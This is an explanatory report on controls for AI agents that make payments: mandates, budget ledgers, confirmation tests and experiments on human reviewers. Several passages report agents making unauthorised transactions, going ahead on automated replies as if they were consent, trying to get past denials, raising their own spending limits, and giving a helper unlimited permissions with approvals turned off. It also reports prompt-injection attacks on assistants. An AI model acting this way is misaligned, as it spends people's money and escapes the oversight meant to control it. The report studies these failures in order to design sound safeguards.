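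In the specification's sample data, the user gives her agent one hour to buy one pair of limited-edition trainers from one shop for up to $200. Thirteen seconds later, the agent signs a payment mandate for $199. If the shop had added 8% sales tax, the payment would have failed because the total would have been $214.92. A merchant that cannot verify a condition can also return an error that brings the user back to approve the final basket.

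AP2's principle is "verifiable intent, not inferred action". The signatures prove which conditions the user approved and can serve as evidence in a dispute, but they don't prove that the agent chose well. If a user allowed any of a dozen pairs of shoes, a malicious web page could still steer the agent to the worst pair, and the conditions would only limit how much the user lost.

An open payment mandate can also cover repeated purchases, with one condition limiting how often the agent may pay and another limiting the total. Suppose the user allows twelve monthly payments and a budget of $1,000. A subscription at $80 a month can run for the whole year because it costs $960. At $90 a month, the first eleven payments total $990, so the software blocks the twelfth. The budget applies to each mandate separately, so a user who signs three such mandates has allowed $3,000 in total.

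AP2 also relies mainly on ordinary code inside the shopping agent to prevent the agent from using one open mandate for two purchases. That code must not sign a second overlapping purchase until it receives a signed rejection of the first. Payment companies may reject overlapping mandates, but the specification doesn't require them to, so the protection is weak if the shopping agent's provider has implemented its part badly.

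The specification is also inconsistent in how it writes amounts. It defines the price range in whole cents, and the sample data use 20000 for $200. But the short example next to the definition has a maximum of 100.50, and the example for budgets has 1000.00, both of which look like dollars. If one program wrote a $1,000 budget as 100000 cents and another read the figure as dollars, the agent could spend $100,000. Version 0.2 is early, and this should be easy to correct.

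### The full check, step by step

A credential or a mandate only partly establishes whether an assistant may make a commitment. An organisation with several assistants and a delegation of authority needs a longer check. The check below largely follows the sequence that *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes for the identity and payments company ChainIT, but adds separate steps for currency and for the review threshold.

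1. Fix the exact action. The software writes out the payer, payee, bank account, amount, currency and purpose in a standard format and computes a hash. For a recurring commitment, it includes the period and the expected number of payments.
2. Convert the currency and add tax and fees. An invoice for €4,600 looks smaller than a $5,000 limit, but at $1.10 to the euro it costs $5,060. The software records the rate, which may move while the payment waits.
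3. Test the scope. The organisation must have delegated this kind of purchase, from this supplier, at this time. The system refuses anything outside the scope or above the hard cap.
4. Reserve the amount from the cumulative budget in one indivisible step. The ledger checks the balance and deducts the amount before it deals with any other request.
5. Compare the amount with the review threshold. A payment below the threshold needs no approval and skips the next step.
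6. Obtain approval for that exact action. The approver must have authority of her own for the amount. She sees the details, and her approval attaches to the hash.
7. Recheck that the approval still holds. Someone may have withdrawn it, lowered the assistant's limit or changed the invoice in the meantime.
8. Execute the payment once. The software issues a permit that works for this payment only, and the payment system computes the hash again before it pays. If the connection fails halfway, the software finds out whether the money went before it tries again.
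9. Record the outcome. A completed payment turns the reservation into spending. A failed or refused one returns the money to the budget.

The reservation comes before the approval because an approver may take hours, and other payments could use up the budget in the meantime. But if a $20,000 request waits over a weekend against a $25,000 budget, the assistant has only $5,000 left for everything else, so reservations should expire.

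The list separates refusal from review, but some designs do not. Wang's toolkit applies eight tests before it signs a payment: the amount, the time, the recipient, the blockchain, the method, whether this is the first payment to that recipient, the remaining balance and the budget. A payment that fails any test goes to the user, who can approve it, so even the limit on the amount triggers review rather than refusal. Like the British Treasury's rule for novel spending, the first-payment test sends a case to a person however small the sum. Wang's targets, which a planned evaluation is meant to test, are to block at least 90% of unauthorised transactions and to block or escalate at most 5% of legitimate ones.

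### A $3,800 invoice, and a payment with two approvers

Blackburn and colleagues illustrate their design with an invented company, Acme. Its procurement agent may pay approved suppliers of cloud services up to US$5,000 per transaction and US$25,000 per month. Jane, the finance director, may approve up to US$100,000 but needs a second approver above US$25,000.

Suppose an established supplier sends an invoice for $3,800, including tax, and the agent has already committed $12,000 this month. The software fixes the details and doesn't need to convert any currency. The supplier is on the approved list. The ledger shows $13,000 left in the budget and deducts $3,800, leaving $9,200. Since the amount is below $5,000, no person has to approve it. The software checks that Jane's delegation to the agent is still in force and issues the single-use permit. The payment then goes out, and the ledger records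 the $3,800 as spent.

Later, two requests for $4,000 each arrive at the same moment, with $5,000 left for the month. If the ledger checked the balance for both requests before deducting either amount, it would approve both, and Acme would exceed its limit by $3,000. Because the ledger checks and deducts in one step, one request succeeds and the other fails. People rarely submit two requests in the same fraction of a second, but a group of assistants easily could.

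The agent then proposes a $50,000 payment to a new supplier. It may prepare this payment but not make it. The amount is twice the agent's monthly budget, so the money has to be reserved from another budget. Jane and a second approver see the same details and approve the same hash, and the software repeats its checks before it pays. Their approval covers only this payment, and the agent's own limit stays at $5,000.

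The same procedure applies to a $60,000 transfer that Jane starts herself. Suppose a fraudster changes the supplier's bank account after Jane has approved the payment but before her colleague has. The new account produces a different hash, so Jane's approval no longer counts and both must review the changed payment. Without the hash, Jane's approval of the real account would still stand, and her colleague might approve the fraudster's.

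None of this helps if the invoice is a convincing fake. Blackburn and colleagues concede that the design cannot stop a properly authorised person from being deceived. Their paper is also a vendor's account of its own architecture and includes no evaluation.

### Approvals that lapse before the payment

Software that does not recheck the approval has caused real faults. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories for three agent products in use. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone rewrote a script after a person had approved it. The vendors have fixed all 17.

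A recheck can also go wrong by testing each condition separately. Suppose Ann approves an invoice for $3,000. The supplier raises it to $3,800, and Bob approves the new version but then withdraws his approval. A program that tests the conditions separately would find that Ann's approval is still in force and that Bob approved the current version, so it would pay $3,800 even though nobody currently approves that amount. Santos-Grueiro therefore requires a single approval that is in force, covers the exact action and rests on facts that are still true. The system must check this in the same indivisible step as the action. If a different system holds the approvals, that system can issue a single-use permit that expires.

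In his tests, five language models worked under a written rule about authorisation while someone changed the approval or the facts it depended on. When they weren't told of the change, all five mostly went ahead, even when they could have looked it up. Timely notices prevented nearly all the unauthorised actions by three of the models, and fewer by the other two.

Enforcement outside the model worked better. In one set of tasks, coding agents published software after someone had revoked the approval. A system that checked only the software accepted all 12 of these releases, while one that also checked the approval accepted none. The extra check added less than a millisecond on average to an operation of about 50 milliseconds. The tasks involved service records and software releases, not payments, but an invoice system would face the same problem with revoked approvals.

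Checking a live record every time is not always possible, so Blackburn and colleagues let low-risk payments rely on a recent copy. The copy is fresh enough if

current time − time of the copy ≤ min(limit for the risk level, limit in the organisation's policy)

If the limits are 60 and 30 minutes, for example, the shorter one applies, so a 40-minute-old copy of the approval record is too old. The organisation accepts that a small payment may still go through on an approval withdrawn 20 minutes earlier. Payments to new suppliers and other high-risk payments require a check of the live record.

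### Budgets split among sub-agents

An assistant organising a conference may delegate travel to one sub-agent and catering to another. If the assistant has a $1,000 limit and gives each sub-agent the same limit, the three can spend $3,000 in total.

Sikaroudi's library instead subtracts whatever a parent agent gives its sub-agents from the parent's own balance. A parent with $1,000 that gives $300 to one sub-agent and $200 to another has $500 left. A parent with a limited budget also cannot give a sub-agent an unlimited one. These rules mainly limit the tokens (the units of text that a model processes), tool calls and dollars used to run the agents, but the arithmetic is the same for purchases.

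Version 0.0.3 of the library mistakenly accepted negative amounts in this arithmetic. If a parent with $1,000 handed over −$500, its new balance was $1,000 − (−$500), or $1,500. Checking that the amount did not exceed the parent's balance would not have caught this, since −$500 is less than $1,000. Checking the total would not have caught it either, because $1,500 and −$500 still add up to $1,000. The same version let an agent continue after its dollar budget had run out. Version 0.0.4 fixed both faults and accepts only finite amounts of zero or more.

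Muruaga instead gives each agent a ceiling no higher than its parent's and counts everything the parent has already used against it. The amount remaining can therefore never grow as authority passes from one agent to the next. This theorem covers a single chain of agents. Two sub-agents working side by side could each stay below the parent's ceiling but together exceed it, unless they draw on one running total.

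Splitting the budget lets sub-agents spend their shares without communicating, but the travel agent may finish with $100 unspent while the catering agent is $50 short. A shared ledger avoids this, although every purchase then has to wait for a reservation. The simplest rule is to forbid sub-agents from spending at all. Acme's procurement agent may not delegate its authority, and version 0.2 of AP2 does not cover the transfer of mandates between shopping agents.

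### Which designs are in use

These designs are at very different stages:

| Design | Stage |
|---|---|
| Fireblocks' policy rules | Documented commercial product |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol's allowance | Published standard; Stripe's token was the first compatible implementation |
| AP2 version 0.2 | Published specification with sample code |
| Sikaroudi's library | Open-source software, tested on simulated airline customers |
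| Wang's toolkit | Open-source software with a planned evaluation |
| Muruaga's chain of limits | Research prototype, tested on simulated attacks |
| Santos-Grueiro's recheck | Research prototype, tested with existing agent software |
| Blackburn and colleagues' full sequence | Vendor's design |

The commercial designs include caps per payment, and Fireblocks adds caps per period and approval above a threshold. The later steps of the full check, especially the exact approval and the recheck, appear mostly in prototypes and in ChainIT's proposal. An organisation that wants all nine steps will probably have to build some of them itself.

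Documentation describes the limits a product can enforce, but a customer may not have switched them all on. If a Fireblocks customer funds an account with $50,000 and sets no restrictive rules, the agent's limit is the full $50,000.

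## Tests of whether assistants ask before they commit

A spending cap in a payment credential holds whatever the model does, but a confirmation usually depends on the model recognising that its next click will buy something and stopping to ask. Developers can test this by giving an assistant tasks that include actions needing confirmation and counting how often it asks first. The share of those actions it asks about is its confirmation recall, so an assistant that asks before 92 out of 100 has a recall of 92%.

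OpenAI has published results of this kind since January 2025 in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. The 2025 figures cover older models and are now mainly of historical interest, but they also show how much can remain unknown even when a model scores high.

### Operator's errors and confirmations

Operator was an assistant that used a web browser by looking at the screen and moving a cursor. According to OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025), the company first sorted actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. Buying the wrong shoes does little harm, so Operator could buy shoes but had to ask the user before completing the purchase. It also had to ask before sending an email or deleting a calendar event. OpenAI considered share trading too risky and barred it. As OpenAI describes it, the policy depended on the kind of action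 and not on the price.

OpenAI tested Operator without these safeguards on 100 prompts like those it expected from users, such as requests to make purchases or manage email. Operator made 13 errors. A user could have reversed eight of them within a few minutes. The other five were to some degree irreversible or possibly severe: Operator emailed the wrong person, twice removed email labels in bulk, put the wrong date on a medication reminder, and ordered the wrong item for a food delivery.

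Only the food order cost money, and probably not much. The medication reminder cost nothing but could have done the most harm, and a threshold based on price would not have triggered a review. Because the sample is small, five serious errors in 100 are compatible with a true rate of anything from about 2% to 11%. The overall error rate of 13% is still far above the 2% in the earlier example of expense claims. With the other inputs unchanged, it would lower the review threshold in that example from $750 to about $115.

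OpenAI then tested the version of Operator with safeguards on 607 tasks in 20 categories of risky action. On average, Operator asked for confirmation in 92% of the cases where it should have, a measure called confirmation recall. If that average weights every task equally, Operator failed to ask in about 49 tasks. OpenAI estimated that confirmations reduced the risk from errors by about 90%, but did not publish the calculation.

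That estimate looks optimistic. If Operator asks before 92% of its wrong actions, the user has to catch about 98% of those errors for a 90% reduction. A user who catches 80% of them would stop about 74% of all errors, and one who catches 40% would stop about 37%.

The estimate also seems to assume that Operator is as likely to ask before a wrong action as before a right one. But the same misunderstanding sometimes causes both the error and the failure to ask. For example, an assistant might mistake a "place order" button for one that saves the basket. It would then make an unwanted purchase without asking, because it hasn't identified the click as a purchase. In that case, recall measured on all tasks would overstate how many bad purchases a confirmation prevents. Soon after its release, Operator bought one user eggs that he had not approved.

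### From Operator to GPT-5.5

In May 2025, OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3, a model trained to reason before it answers. OpenAI (2025) reported that recall on the same confirmation test rose from 92% to 94%, and that the new version asked before every financial transaction in the set. Categories in the set averaged about 30 tasks. If the financial category was about that size, the true failure rate could still be almost 10% despite the perfect score.

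ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, combined Operator's browser with tools for research and for running code. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), its overall recall was 91.0%, and it asked before 100% of financial transactions and 99.9% of high-stakes communications. OpenAI considers the 91.0% an underestimate because many apparent failures were scoring errors. The same table gives 90.8% for the original Operator and 92.1% for the o3 version, each slightly below its earlier score. Since repeating the measurement moved the scores by one or two points, differences of that size between the three products mean little.

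The change in refusals was clearer. The models were supposed to refuse some financial tasks, such as transfers between accounts, even if the user consented. The o3 version of Operator refused 98% of these high-stakes tasks, while ChatGPT agent refused only 89%. In effect, OpenAI had set a hard cap of zero on account transfers, but it relied partly on the model to enforce the cap, and ChatGPT agent failed to refuse 11% of the test cases. The agent may still have asked the user before acting in those cases, which the refusal score does not measure.

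Until March 2026, OpenAI trained its models to follow one fixed policy on when to ask for confirmation. It then trained GPT-5.4 Thinking to follow a written policy included in the model's instructions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). OpenAI sets the rules for high-risk actions, and developers who build on the model can set their own for the rest. OpenAI also wrote a new version of the confirmation test, so scores from before and after the change are not comparable.

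| Model or product | Test | General score | Financial transactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator (January 2025) | Old | 92% | No separate figure |
| Operator with o3 (May 2025) | Old | 94% | 100% |
| ChatGPT agent (July 2025) | Old | 91% | 100% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking (March 2026) | New | 94% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | New | 94% | 100% |

The last two rows come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026). Its general category excludes financial transactions and high-stakes communications, while the general scores from 2025 are averages over the whole test. Two older models were also given the new test. Across all four models, the financial scores ranged from 99% to 100% and the general scores from 91% to 94%. Moving a meeting or accepting an invitation would presumably fall in the general category. If so, these assistants were a little less reliable at asking before committing someone's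 time than before spending money.

By the spring of 2026 the financial score was nearly perfect. OpenAI's next set of results suggests that this was because the test had become too easy, rather than because the problem was nearly solved.

### GPT-6 Astra and unauthorised transactions

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports what the assistant, released in September 2026, did in tests as well as whether it asked first. The tests used simulated workplaces with applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales. The testers deliberately made the tasks adversarial, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task could be completed safely. A "misaligned outcome" was any of several kinds of harm that the user had not authorised, including a transaction, a disclosure of data, a message to an outsider or the destruction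 of files.

OpenAI ran the tests with and without the written confirmation policy, which sets out when the model should stop and ask. Users get the policy by default. The comparison models are three versions of GPT-5.6, called Luna, Terra and Sol.

| Rate in adversarial tests | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised transactions, without policy | 33.5% | 24.6% | 38.0% | 6.8% |
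| Unauthorised transactions, with policy | 5.3% | 4.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| All misaligned outcomes, without policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| All misaligned outcomes, with policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model is significantly less likely than Sol to make unauthorised transactions. Both pairs of figures support this, but the drop from 38.0% to 6.8% is for models without the policy. For a user with the default settings, the relevant drop is from 7.4% to 4.3%, which is much smaller but still a real improvement if it holds up.

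Replacing Sol with Astra cut the rate of unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths, and adding the policy to Sol cut it by almost as much. With the policy, all three older models came within about three percentage points of Astra. Terra's rate was 4.6% against Astra's 4.3%, but OpenAI does not give the number of tests behind each figure, so this gap could easily be chance. Some of Astra's other rates were slightly higher with the policy than without it (4.5% against 4.3% for disclosing data), which is probably also noise.

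The written policy, an instruction to the model, prevented most of the unauthorised transactions that Sol would otherwise have made, but still left 7.4%. An organisation should therefore both write the policy and keep the cap in the payment system.

GPT-5.5 scored 100% for recall on financial transactions in April, but Sol, from the next generation, made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of these tests with the policy switched on. The two results come from different models and different tests, so they don't contradict each other. The gap is most likely due to the difficulty of the tasks. An assistant that reliably asks at an obvious checkout page may fail to identify accepting a quotation as a commitment to pay, or may wrongly treat an earlier message as permission.

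These percentages don't estimate how often an assistant overspends in ordinary use, because OpenAI designed the tasks to cause trouble. However, a model that recognises a test may behave better than it would at work. In a separate simulation of coding work, Astra's written reasoning referred to being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had fewer serious faults than Sol when OpenAI left those cases out, which is mildly reassuring. OpenAI gives no such breakdown for the transactions.

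Attackers can also cause an assistant to spend money without asking. Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems, tried 1,810 selected prompt injections on Astra and Sol, with aims that included stealing data, damaging systems and making unauthorised payments. With 15 attempts at each scenario, the estimated success rate was 8.5% against Astra and 27.0% against Sol. OpenAI ran its own attacks on dots, its always-on assistants that run on Astra. Testers sent each dot 500 emails, of which 166 were attacks, including some attempts to divert a payment. None of the 16,600 attack emails in 100 runs succeeded. Dots follow their own policy on when to ask for confirmation, and the attacks and tasks differed from Gray Swan's, so the zero success rate applies only to this kind of attack on this product.

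### Asking, and respecting the answer

An assistant can ask for permission and then act without getting it. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity exercises in which it could attack systems outside its assignment. Astra tried to ask the user for permission in 81% of cases, but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning identified the messages as automated. The exercises did not involve spending, but an expense assistant would make the same mistake if it treated an out-of-office reply as a manager's consent, and a recall test would still give it full credit for asking.

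An assistant can also keep trying after a refusal. OpenAI tested its models on tasks where a barrier, such as a denial of access, had just blocked an action and the right response was to respect it. Sol looked for a way round in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Most of the barriers protected nothing very important, and OpenAI ran the test without other controls that might have blocked the attempts. In a similar test, where the denial came from an automated second reviewer, Sol tried to get past it in 5% of runs, mostly by repeating much the same command, and Astra never did. An organisation with a hard cap therefore also needs to close off other routes to the money, since an assistant refused a $6,000 payment might try two of $3,000.

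Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues report in *I-HITL* (2026) that nine of the ten models they tested raised their own spending limit at least once during an ordinary payment task, so the strength of a limit depends on how well an organization controls who can change it.

An assistant can also remove the need to ask. In one of OpenAI's simulations, a user wanted an hourly helper that would check software for errors, fix them and merge the fixes when certain conditions were met. Without asking the user, Astra gave the helper every available permission in the connected applications and turned off approval for individual actions. This in effect gave the helper standing approval with no limit. Serious faults of all kinds were rare in this simulation, with 34 flags in 54,218 tasks for Astra and 73 for Sol, but a single fault like this one would affect every later run of the helper.

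Permission may also change while the assistant is working. OpenAI tested dots on 49 tasks in which something relevant changed partway through, such as someone withdrawing a permission. Dots responded correctly in 45, including all 17 in which a permission explicitly changed. With only 17 such tasks, the true failure rate could still be up to about 16%, so the result is encouraging but not conclusive. Dots did better than the other models Santos-Grueiro tested, which mostly went ahead when nobody told them that an approval had lapsed, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison.

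Long sequences of work were harder. In another test, each dot did five or ten related tasks between a first task and a final one. Its permissions often changed between tasks, and it had to infer them from business records and earlier decisions. Dots exceeded their authority in a moderately serious way in 8.6% of samples with five tasks in between, and in 19.7% with ten. Typically, they edited a shared document or used information from an unrelated task. OpenAI saw no severe breach. Assistants could make the same mistake with spending limits. For example, an assistant told on Monday that it may spend up to $2,000 on a conference might still rely on that figure when it books a holiday on Thursday.

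Users can make this worse by telling an assistant to stop asking. OpenAI's testers tried scenarios in which a dot was told never to ask permission and to work entirely alone. Early tests showed that dots needed to be better at seeking confirmation, so OpenAI changed the dots' confirmation policy. The change dealt with the problem in the scenarios the testers retried.

### What recall leaves out

An assistant can raise its recall by asking more often, and unnecessary questions never lower it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 actions need a confirmation. An assistant that asks before 46 of those and before 40 harmless ones has a recall of 92%, and its user answers 86 questions. An assistant that asks before all 1,000 has a recall of 100%. At ten seconds a question, the first takes up about 14 minutes of its user's time and the second almost three hours. The second would also be the worse safeguard if its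 user learned to press "yes" without looking.

A fair test would therefore report precision, the share of questions that were necessary, alongside recall. Precision is 53% for the first assistant and 5% for the second. OpenAI did count needless refusals for Operator. In one test, the o3 version wrongly refused 13% of acceptable tasks, and the original version 30%. OpenAI's 2025 confirmation results include no similar count of needless confirmations. It did check GPT-5.4 Thinking for "requesting unnecessary confirmations", which it classed as a form of deception. That check used typical ChatGPT conversations, so it may not reflect how often an assistant interrupts someone during a purchase.

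Recall also doesn't measure whether the question gave the correct total, or whether the user read it. "Shall I complete the order?" counts as much as a question that names the seller, the price and the delivery date. An assistant also passes the test if it asks an employee about a purchase that only her manager can approve.

Recall matters less if the payment system requires approval for every purchase, rather than leaving the model to decide when to ask. ChatGPT Wallet, which lets assistants pay without seeing the user's card details, works this way, according to The Insider's *OpenAI запустила ChatGPT Wallet* ("OpenAI has launched ChatGPT Wallet"). Before each purchase, the user checks the goods, the total and the card, then approves the payment by face or fingerprint. If the wallet works as described and the assistant has no other way to pay, the assistant cannot buy anything without the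 user's approval. OpenAI reportedly expects that users will eventually leave purchases to their assistants, within spending limits, categories and dates that they set beforehand.

Once users do that, the amount matters, and the confirmation scores are little help. OpenAI does not break them down by amount, and in a test where every purchase needs a confirmation, a perfect assistant asks about a $4 coffee and a $4,000 computer alike. Its score does not show whether it would follow the rule "ask before spending more than $500", which requires finding the right total and comparing it with the limit.

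Testing such a rule would take cases close to the limit. Suppose the assistant has to ask before it commits more than $500 on one purchase or more than $1,500 in a week. These cases would each expose a different fault, and all but the last two assume that it has spent nothing yet that week:

| Case | Correct action | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| A chair for $499, including tax | Buy | Asks whenever an amount is near the limit |
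| A chair for $501, including tax | Ask | Treats the limit as approximate |
| A chair for $470 plus 8% tax, or $507.60 | Ask | Compares the price before tax |
| A chair for €460 at $1.10 to the euro, or $506 | Ask | Ignores the currency |
| A subscription at $45 a month for at least a year, or $540 | Ask | Counts only the first payment |
| A $400 purchase after three others at the same price that week | Ask | Loses track of the running total |
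| The second of two $300 chairs, ordered separately for the same office | Ask | Treats one commitment as two |

The first case matters as much as the others, because without it an assistant could pass by asking every time. Testers would have to repeat each case, since a language model can get the same sum right on one run and wrong on the next. About 300 runs without a failure would show that the true failure rate for that case is probably below 1%. Testers should also vary where the total appears, putting it sometimes on a checkout page and sometimes in the ninth line of an email.

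Ordinary code can do most of this arithmetic, and an organisation that follows the nine-step check needs the model only to supply the correct fields. The exception is the last case, where a person or a system has to know what the chairs are for in order to recognise that the two orders are one commitment.

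## Studies of whether reviewers catch the errors

Human review protects an organisation only if the reviewer notices errors. She may miss them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when other evidence contradicts it. She may also miss them because of approval fatigue, in which attention declines after a long run of sound requests. Sending her fewer requests may reduce fatigue but does nothing about automation bias. Most of the experiments involve mammograms or computer commands rather than expense claims, so their figures are only a rough guide to d, the reviewer's catch rate in the threshold formula.

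### Deference to a recommendation

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, credits an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues with the clearest estimate of automation bias. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

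| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got most of these mammograms wrong. Part of the gap may come from correct suggestions helping reviewers, since the figures compare good advice with bad advice rather than with no advice. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than a usable product's would be.

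A manager is in a similar position when an expense assistant that has been right for weeks marks a duplicate claim as "compliant, recommend approval". Hiding the recommendation until she has recorded her own view could help, though it would make each review slower.

### Attention after many prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on attention in which a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, in a practice environment. Claude Code can ask for permission before it runs a command. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the evaluation measured.

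Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The drop from 17% to 5% is consistent with approval fatigue, but fatigue can't explain why 83% of testers approved the command early on. They may have cared less because the code wasn't their own. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomly chose when the planted command appeared, so the testers who saw it late may have differed in other ways. The company also used the result to justify replacing these prompts with its own automated reviewer. Even so, a catch rate of 13.6% is far below the 37.5% needed to make reviewing expense claims worthwhile under the earlier illustrative costs.

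### Approval rates and planted errors

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to the same article. Anthropic's earlier *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a figure of 93%. Users reject 39% of the whole plans that Claude presents for approval, so they don't simply agree to everything.

Many users also turn off the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. Anthropic's separate report on agent autonomy, as summarised by jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki and a weak source, found that the use of automatic approval rose from 20% among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may therefore still be supervising the agent, but by watching and stepping in instead of approving each step. According to Anthropic's text,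 reposted in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), part of the explanation may also be that manual approval is the default and users are changing the setting to suit themselves.

A high approval rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most requests may deserve approval. If 2% of requests are wrong, a perfect reviewer approves 98%. A reviewer who catches 80% of the errors approves 98.4%, one who catches 40% approves 99.2%, and one who never reads anything approves 100%. These rates are too close together to show how well someone reviews, and a few mistaken refusals would make them even harder to tell apart.

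An organisation can measure a reviewer's catch rate directly by planting requests it knows to be wrong, such as a duplicate receipt or a supplier's invoice with an altered bank account, and counting how many the reviewer stops. Thirty planted errors are roughly enough to tell a good reviewer from a poor one. A reviewer who catches 24 probably has a true catch rate between 63% and 90%, and one who catches 12 probably has a rate between 25% and 58%. The software must not pay a planted request that the reviewer approves. Planted errors should also be rare and resemble real ones, because a reviewer who expects a trick in every batch will read more carefully than usual.

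Reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to whether they have caught the errors. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes an experiment in which 36 people did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects without any visible failure. Participants who missed these defects were often highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misread it.

### People supervising an agent that spends

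*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested supervision of spending more directly. In it, 113 people who didn't work in software supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent took 18 actions, 11 that were necessary for the user's tasks and seven that went beyond them. One group approved or denied every action. In a second group, a model let eight actions through and sent the other ten, including all seven that went beyond the tasks, to the participant. A third group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, one of which was spending money.

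| Unrequested action | Approved: person decides everything | Approved: model screens first | Approved: person's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Buy a $25 airport lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| All seven | 40% | 46% | 67% |

The percentages in the last column count only participants who were asked about the action under their own rules. For spending, that was 31 of 35, because nearly everyone chose "ask". Even if the other four had all refused, 54% of the group would have approved the insurance, still well above the 35% in the first group. Writing a rule therefore didn't make people stricter. It mostly postponed the decision, and they then said yes. Participants explicitly approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that ran in this group.

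Some of these approvals are less clearly errors than a duplicate payment is. The insurance, for example, went beyond the task, but a participant might have been happy to have it for $12. Yan also assigned later recruits only to the group with standing rules, which weakens the comparison between groups.

The experiment gives little evidence that showing people fewer prompts is enough to make them careful. Participants in the screened group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were for unrequested actions, yet they approved slightly more of those actions than the first group. However, participants in the first group took only about two and a half minutes to make all their decisions, which is probably too short a time to get tired.

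Supervision can still help when a website is designed to manipulate the buyer. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising a web agent were less likely to fall for manipulative designs in 14 of 16 tasks, partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected. But they also paid less attention to the rest of the page. A shopper watching an agent add a chair to the basket, for example, could easily miss the delivery charge beside it. Eight of the participants said they switched between reading the agent's plan and watching its live actions, and often missed actions that changed too fast.

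### What the approval screen shows

Many approval prompts give the reviewer very little information. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most prompts in production show a raw command on one line, and some ask only "Allow this action?" with no context. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files. User review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect.

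Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much better people judge an agent's requests when the approval screen gives them more information. They divided 80 volunteers among four screens, each adding information to the one before. Every volunteer judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe, from email, document and purchasing tasks. In one example, the user had said that an auditor could receive only summary totals. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a report, then asked to send the report to the auditor. The recipient and file name both looked fine, so only someone who knew what the report contained could see the problem.

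| Screen | Unsafe requests caught | Sound requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Plus the exact details of the action | 56.7% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Plus the user's original instruction and a log of earlier steps | 67.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, organised around the consequence | 75.8% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

The last screen stated the combined effect of the earlier steps and the pending action in one place, with links to the evidence. Volunteers worked faster with it than with the log and caught more unsafe requests, but the sample is too small to rule out chance as the reason they caught more. The improvement across the first three screens was larger. Better screens also made people refuse slightly more of the sound requests. For violations that depended on several linked steps, the last screen did no better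 than the log, and volunteers let seven of 30 through with each.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effects of the four items that an approver of payments would most want to see: the exact amount, the payee, the total to date, and the reason the request reached her. The exact amount is not enough, since all of Yan's participants saw the prices of the insurance and the lounge pass. The total to date has the strongest case by analogy, because it summarises history that the reviewer would otherwise have to reconstruct. A claim that reads "$480, hotel" looks harmless, but the approver can see what to question and why the claim reached her if it reads "$480, hotel, seventh claim this week, bringing the total to $3,360 against a limit of $3,000". Researchers could easily test each item separately with planted errors.

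A clearer display can also mislead reviewers. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned display of an agent's activity on 12 people. They found errors faster with it, but when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent had been right. A reviewer who trusts the summary is unlikely to notice if the software calculates the running total wrongly.

### When reviewing fewer requests catches more

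Suppose an assistant sends a manager 200 requests a day, and four of them (2%) are wrong. Suppose also that she catches 80% of the errors when she sees only 20 requests and 40% when she sees all 200.

If she reviews everything, she catches 1.6 errors a day on average. If she reviews 20 requests chosen at random, they contain 0.4 errors on average and she catches 0.32, so careful reading doesn't make up for the 180 requests she never sees. Reviewing fewer requests can be worthwhile only if she picks the ones with the most money at stake.

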